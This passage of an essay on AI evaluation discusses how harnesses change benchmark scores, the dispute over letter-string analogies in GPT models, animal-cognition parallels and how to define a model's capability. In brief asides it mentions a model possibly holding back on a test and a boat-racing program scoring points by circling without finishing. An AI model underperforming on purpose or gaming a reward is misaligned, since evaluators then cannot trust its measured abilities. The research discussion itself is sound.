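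Other experiments have run several models through several harnesses. In one from June 2026, the choice of harness changed scores by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require searching the web and reading files. In a July experiment with coding agents, scores differed by 0 to 8 points, although token use varied up to 40-fold. In the Corral study of AI scientists, published in April, Ríos-García and colleagues attributed 1.5% of the explained variance to the harness.

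The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A coding agent's work stays on disk. If the harness drops part of the history, the agent can reopen the file or rerun the tests, so most harnesses that can edit files and run commands provide the essentials. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model that has lost its record of what a move did has to take another action to find out. GAIA's questions may fall between the two. A harness that can't open a certain kind of file could make some questions impossible, while others would need only a search.

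The size of the effect also depends on which harnesses the experimenter compares. It will be small if both are good and large if one has a serious fault. "Up to 28 points" is the largest of many differences, and the largest difference tends to grow as the experimenter tries more combinations.

The Corral figure looks much smaller than the others partly because it is a share of variance rather than a number of points. If the explained differences in success had a standard deviation of 30 points and two harnesses were used equally often, 1.5% of the variance would correspond to a gap of about seven points between them, which is within the range found for coding.

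A factor's share of the variance depends heavily on what the experimenter varies. In the 12 Astra scores, the harness accounts for about 85% of the variance and reasoning effort for much of the rest. But all 12 runs used the same model, so differences between models could not add to the variance, and the result doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models.

The 40-fold range in tokens shows that equal scores can hide large differences. Suppose two coding harnesses both solve a task, one with 10,000 tokens and the other with 400,000. Without a limit, they get the same mark. If the evaluator stops every run at 100,000 tokens, only the first succeeds. A harness that seems to have no effect on ability in one experiment could therefore have a large effect in another with a tighter token limit.

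### One harness for all, or the best for each

Testing every model in the same harness prevents one developer from gaining an advantage through better software, and ARC Prize uses its standard harness for this purpose. But identical software can still hinder some models more than others. A harness that drops private reasoning hinders a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than it hinders a model that writes its plans in its replies. Sclar and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale with prompt layouts. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

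Testing each model in its best harness avoids that problem but creates others. Nobody knows which harness is best, only which is best so far. Someone who saw only Sol's official 13.3% on the public games, for example, could not have known that the same model would reach 95% with Schema. A company that spends six months improving a harness will also tend to beat one that spends a week, even if their models are equally good. And a harness tuned on the test games may contain some of the answers.

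An evaluator could reduce these problems by giving each team the same practice games and the same time to build a harness, then scoring the teams on games none of them has seen. ARC Prize's competition does something similar, with fixed limits on hardware and running time. But the teams choose their own models, so the competition identifies the best combination of model and harness. To compare models, an evaluator would need each team to use all of them.

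The right choice of harness also depends on the claim. A company choosing a model for its own product should test it in the harness it will use. To claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator needs the strongest harness available. Anyone relying on the standard harness would have concluded that Astra could manage less than two-thirds of ARC-AGI-3. To claim that one model is better than another, an evaluator should ideally test both in several harnesses and check whether the order holds. If it changes, as it did for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the evaluator has to decide whether to treat each model and its harness as a single system.

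Researchers on both sides of the July dispute wanted more information about harnesses. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if the settings and cost were clearly reported. OpenAI warned that a benchmark score depends on the settings, harness and prompt as well as the model. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and replays of the games, and promises to disclose any tools a model can use.

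The ARC-AGI-3 cases suggest that a report should also say what the harness keeps from earlier steps and how it handles a full context, since changing those two things tripled Sol's score. It should give the stopping rule, the reasoning effort, the set of games, the number of runs and the rule for choosing between runs. Without the last two, readers couldn't tell that Schema's scores included second attempts.

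This information helps only if it is reported with the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that each of its results uses one of two harnesses. The foundation's separate results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, with no harness label on either score.

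## When a changed interface changes the ability tested

A harness that keeps a model's notes removes a burden that few people would call part of solving a puzzle. A harness that lets the model run programs may also remove part of the puzzle, because a program can do some of the solving. When any control makes a test easier, the score may rise because the evaluator removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested or because they removed part of the task.

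### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have argued about this using puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologist Taylor Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of problem, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. But the ordinary alphabet appears throughout a model's training text, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 problems with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type.

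Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic. They printed an alphabet above each problem. In the altered alphabets, they had moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. People's accuracy was about the same with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet changed and was lowest with symbols.

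In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to both critiques, arguing that the models' real difficulty was counting. One of the shuffled alphabets contains the stretches "k w b f z t n" and "q a h v g m u". If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? In this alphabet m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f, so the answer is k w b t. Webb and colleagues argued that a solver has to convert the letters into positions, and that language models of the time were bad at counting along a list. They therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find each letter's position without being told to. Its accuracy was then no longer reliably different from that of about 200 people. The result held for a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised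 the published problems.

GPT-4 still got only 70 of the 120 problems right with code. It solved 64 of the 80 that involved extending a sequence, moving a letter forwards or backwards, or deleting a repeated letter, but only 6 of the 40 that involved repairing or sorting a jumbled sequence. In 22 of those 34 failures, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as "swap the second and fourth letters". People often do this too, so these errors are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

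The experiment also changed how much GPT-4 could write. Without code, it had to answer with no explanation, but with code it could write out its reasoning at length, which might have helped by itself. Better evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It solved the one in which it used code to measure the gap and failed the other nine, in which it didn't. Even so, deciding to measure the gap may be part of seeing the analogy.

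### Whether counting was the obstacle

Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the new order. They had checked whether the models understood these terms by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 always got the next letter right, and got the previous one right at least 97% of the time. If a problem took five such steps, each with a 97% chance of success, GPT-4 would still solve 86% of them.

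That is good evidence that GPT-4 could find neighbouring letters, but it doesn't entirely rule out counting as a source of difficulty. Like the apes that could use a stick but not while learning the maze, GPT-4 may have been able to look up one letter but not keep track of several while working out a rule. The check also covered only steps of one place, whereas half of Webb and colleagues' problems involved steps of two.

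The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Lewis and Mitchell quote Hofstadter and Mitchell's original description, which says that arithmetic should play no part in these puzzles. If a model does have to count, then, both sides should regard counting as an auxiliary demand. They disagree about whether it has to, or whether its trouble is with applying "next" in an unfamiliar order. Experiments could help to settle that:

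| Test | If counting is the obstacle | If the unfamiliar order is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which letter is two places after v, with no analogy | Frequent failures | Few failures |
| Cut the shuffled alphabet to ten letters | Large gain | Little gain |
| Let the model look up "two places after v", but show it no position numbers | Large gain | Little gain |
| Replace every letter with its position number | Large gain | Large gain |

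The last test, which is close to what GPT-4's code did, can't distinguish the explanations because it turns b f z t into 6 7 8 9, a much more familiar sequence. To isolate counting, an experimenter needs the third test, which supplies the count but keeps the strange order. Each test should also use the same rule about whether the model may explain itself.

Some existing results are evidence against the counting explanation. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest symbol problems used lists of only ten symbols, which should have been easier to count along than 26 letters, yet the models did worst on them. However, there were only 40 of these problems, and the symbols themselves may have caused difficulty. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) also used a ten-symbol list, along with the Latin and Greek alphabets. It tested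 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, and Lewis and Mitchell report that the models did poorly compared with people on the altered versions.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in a puzzle that has no list to count along. The solver fills in the missing number in a three-by-three grid, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in nine out of nine cases. Perhaps filling a gap in the middle is harder for a model trained to continue text. That would be another auxiliary demand, but the defence of the model becomes less convincing if each failure needs a new one.

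### Keeping the explanation testable

Someone who believes that a model has an ability can always blame its failures on another task demand, as Macphail could with contextual variables. To make the claim testable, they have to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

One safeguard is to say in advance which change will help, on which problems, and what result would count against the prediction. If a researcher tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to help. A researcher who finds a helpful change by searching should therefore repeat it on new problems before concluding anything. Webb and colleagues did reasonably well here, since they proposed that counting was the obstacle before they tried the code. But they explained the nine failures without code only after seeing them, so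 researchers should test that explanation by instructing GPT-4 to measure every gap and checking whether those failures disappear.

Anyone who blames a subject's failure on an extra demand in the task should also show that the demand causes failure by itself. If it does, adding it to a task the subject can already do should lower the score. Kirchhofer and colleagues tested this by putting dogs that could follow pointing behind the chimpanzees' barrier. For letter strings, a researcher could ask GPT-4 which letter comes two places after v, which requires counting but no analogy. If GPT-4 answered easily, counting would be a poor explanation of its failures on the harder problems, unless it failed because it had to count and draw an analogy at once. The researcher could test that by combining counting with some other kind of reasoning.

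Finally, the change should not help subjects that lack the ability. A calculator would fail this condition in a test of mental arithmetic, because it helps people who can't do mental arithmetic. In the letter-string case, the researcher could give the same code tool to a model that fails these analogies even with the ordinary alphabet, whose order it can already reproduce. If that model also improved to the level of people, the tool would be helping with more than counting.

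This last condition is the hardest to meet, because the researcher has to know which subjects lack the ability, and that is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. Researchers can sometimes build artificial agents that lack it, as Burden and colleagues did with their 30 imaginary agents. With animals and infants, the best substitute is usually a version of the task in which the ability would be useless. If the change raises scores there too, it must be helping in some other way.

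### How new a task has to be

Researchers can defend a claim of ability by blaming failures on hidden demands in the test, and they can defend a denial of ability in much the same way by attributing successes to simple rules. In *More Rope Tricks*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that no success could ever be enough to establish one kind of claim about animals. Povinelli, who ran the trap-table experiments, counts his former self among the researchers he criticises.

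In one experiment, seven chimpanzees, all about 20 years old, had already taken part in hundreds of studies. Food sat on a sliding block with an upright peg. An ape could drag the block closer with a hook, with a loop of rope around the peg, or with an untied rope that the experimenter draped around the peg. With the untied rope, the ape had to hold both ends, because pulling only one dragged the rope off the peg. The apes never failed with the hook or the loop. Only two of the seven succeeded on their first try with the untied rope, but by the fourth try, five had learned what to do.

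Those five may have succeeded without understanding how a rope transmits force. Povinelli and Henley distinguish that kind of *higher-order* reasoning, which uses an abstract idea such as force, from *first-order* reasoning about relations the animal can perceive. An ape could succeed by noticing that pulling two lengths of rope moves the block and pulling one does not. Higher-order reasoning would also need these perceptions, which an animal can have without the abstract idea, so any success it could produce also has a possible first-order explanation.

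Researchers usually try to avoid this problem by making the task new. It must be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of, but different enough that the animal can't solve it from past experience. Povinelli and Henley call this an "unprincipled titration", because researchers have no theory for choosing the right amount of novelty. Their apes had handled ropes, hooks and burlap sacks for nearly two decades, so even a perfect score from the first trial could have come from that experience. But the apes would have no reason to do well with an object unlike anything they knew.

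Povinelli and Henley apply the argument to an experiment in which apes learned to pull up the heavier of several hanging containers, because the heavy ones held food. The apes did less well when a colour marked the food instead. The original researchers concluded that apes are more sensitive to causal cues than to arbitrary ones. Povinelli and Henley agree but argue that apes, having lifted food all their lives, may be tracking effort without any concept of weight. Henley raises the same question about a 2019 claim that New Caledonian crows understand weight as a cause.

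The argument is right that success doesn't prove higher-order reasoning, but success can still be useful evidence for it. Suppose an ape with only first-order reasoning had a one-in-ten chance of solving a new rope problem at once, and an ape that understood force had a nine-in-ten chance. An immediate solution would then favour understanding by nine to one. Povinelli and Henley's strongest point is that nobody knows how likely an ape with only first-order reasoning is to succeed. To estimate that, researchers would need a theory of what first-order reasoning can't do, or can do only slowly, and they know of none.

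Researchers can still test particular simple rules, such as "grab both lengths and pull". Most of the apes came to grab both lengths of the loop too, although one was enough. This fits the rule, but holding both lengths also took less effort, so an ape that understood ropes might have done the same. Megan, one of the two slowest learners, was the only ape that always pulled a single length of the loop, and she began half of her trials with the untied rope by taking both ends. She distinguished the two ropes more consistently than some apes that got more food, so counting successes may not be the best way to detect understanding. Her behaviour would still fit a slightly longer rule about loops and loose ends.

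The trap tests that changed both the apparatus and the visible cues excluded some simple rules, but they could never exclude all of them. Salay (2022), in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley challenge*, takes up Povinelli and Henley's demand that researchers say what mechanism a higher-order ability needs, but argues that the pair's own account of that mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Altered alphabets involve a similar choice, since Lewis and Mitchell wanted problems that a model could understand but had probably not seen. They sensibly moved 2, 5, 10 and then 20 letters, so their results showed how performance changed with novelty and didn't depend on one arbitrary amount.

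### What counts as an auxiliary demand

Evidence about causes can't by itself show whether a demand is part of the ability being tested. For a demand to count as auxiliary, Millière and Rathkopf require that it lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability. Experiments can test the first condition, but the second depends on what the ability means. Having to explain which sentence is more grammatical meets both conditions in a test of sensitivity to grammar, but it would not be auxiliary in a test of how well someone can teach grammar.

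Millière and Rathkopf add a useful test of where a failure comes from. Some of a system's parts and operations explain its successes, and a failure that comes from other parts is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. They describe small networks trained on addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. A network can develop a general method for such sums but keep making mistakes because answers it memorised earlier still interfere, until training removes those answers. Looking inside the network before then shows that the method is already there. Millière and Rathkopf consider such inspection the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor is lowering performance, but warn that researchers can also find structures in a network that do little to produce its behaviour.

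They describe two human-centred biases. One is assuming that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. The other, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's success because it didn't get there the way a person would. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method can still add, whereas one that looks up memorised sums can't, because it will fail on new ones. On this view, the fact that people don't solve letter strings by numbering the alphabet is no objection to GPT-4's code. Lewis and Mitchell's objection is better: numbering helps much less with repairing and sorting than with moving a letter along. Their objection is about generality, and researchers could test it with more problems of different types.

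Millière and Rathkopf lean towards Webb and colleagues on the counting dispute. They point out that people also have to track how many steps to take, but can glance back at the alphabet. That explains how the same demand could burden models more than people, but doesn't show that the demand caused the models' failures.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. For example, he suggests that a child's ten minutes with a toy could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples, because the child sees it from many angles and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. Critics who say that neural networks need far more examples than a child does may therefore be undercounting the child's. Similarly, human players of *Fallout 4* have built and dismantled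 statues for 12 hours to gain points, and nobody concludes that they have misunderstood the game, yet critics have mocked a program that scored points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without finishing.

Lewis and Mitchell avoided the worst of this by testing people on the same problems. But when a problem added three complications, such as reversing the order or inserting irrelevant letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got about 20%, so the evidence that people reason more robustly than models comes mostly from the simplest problems. *Language Models as Models of Language* points out a related inconsistency in how researchers treat grammatical slips, which they excuse in people as lapses of performance but count against a model's competence.

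Buckner also distrusts the word "competence", because researchers can define it to suit their interests. He is especially wary of claims that a system lacks "real" or "genuine" learning. One group reserved "real learning" for learners who can justify what they know with formal definitions and proofs, which would mean that children don't really learn to walk. Critics can make such a definition stricter each time a machine meets it. Defenders of a model can do the opposite by calling each thing it can't do auxiliary. Researchers can guard against both by defining the ability before they see the scores.

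### Where the model ends and the harness begins

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". A model may hold back on a test, and no change of format can rule that out.

Their account depends on what counts as the model, which they define as the mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Everything else is a background condition of the test, including the method of choosing a token from the scores, the hidden instructions a company adds and any system that runs code the model writes. By this definition, GPT-4 with the ability to run code and GPT-4 without it were the same model tested under different background conditions.

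That draws the line clearly, but the evaluator still has to decide which background conditions are fair. If any tool is allowed, a model that can pass a sum to a calculator counts as able to do arithmetic. With no tools at all, the model can't produce text, because something outside the model has to turn its scores into words. The reasonable choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

When a question is about a mechanism, such as whether the network itself can find the relation in an analogy, the evaluator should credit the model and the harness separately. In Webb and colleagues' published example, GPT-4 came up with the idea of numbering the letters, wrote the code, and identified that the last position had gone up by two. The code interpreter did the lookups and carried out the final step. This is decent evidence that the model found the rule once it had the numbers, but not that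 it could count. A useful check is to swap in a much weaker model. If it does as well in the same harness, the harness probably accounts for most of the score, as in the program that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games by replaying human moves.

Other questions are about a product. A hospital that buys a system for summarising patients' notes doesn't care which part of it does the counting, so it should judge the model and harness as one system. Harding and Sharadin add that the test material should resemble what the model will meet in use. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain more of those reviews. If the harness changes, the product is different and the hospital should test it again.

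GPT-6 Astra's very different scores in two harnesses showed that testing in a single harness isn't enough to find the most a system could do. The evaluator has to consider the harnesses that someone could plausibly build with the time and money available. People can also supply what a model lacks. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that couldn't create it alone. An evaluator worried about malware would therefore need to test the model both in its best harness and with such programmers using it.
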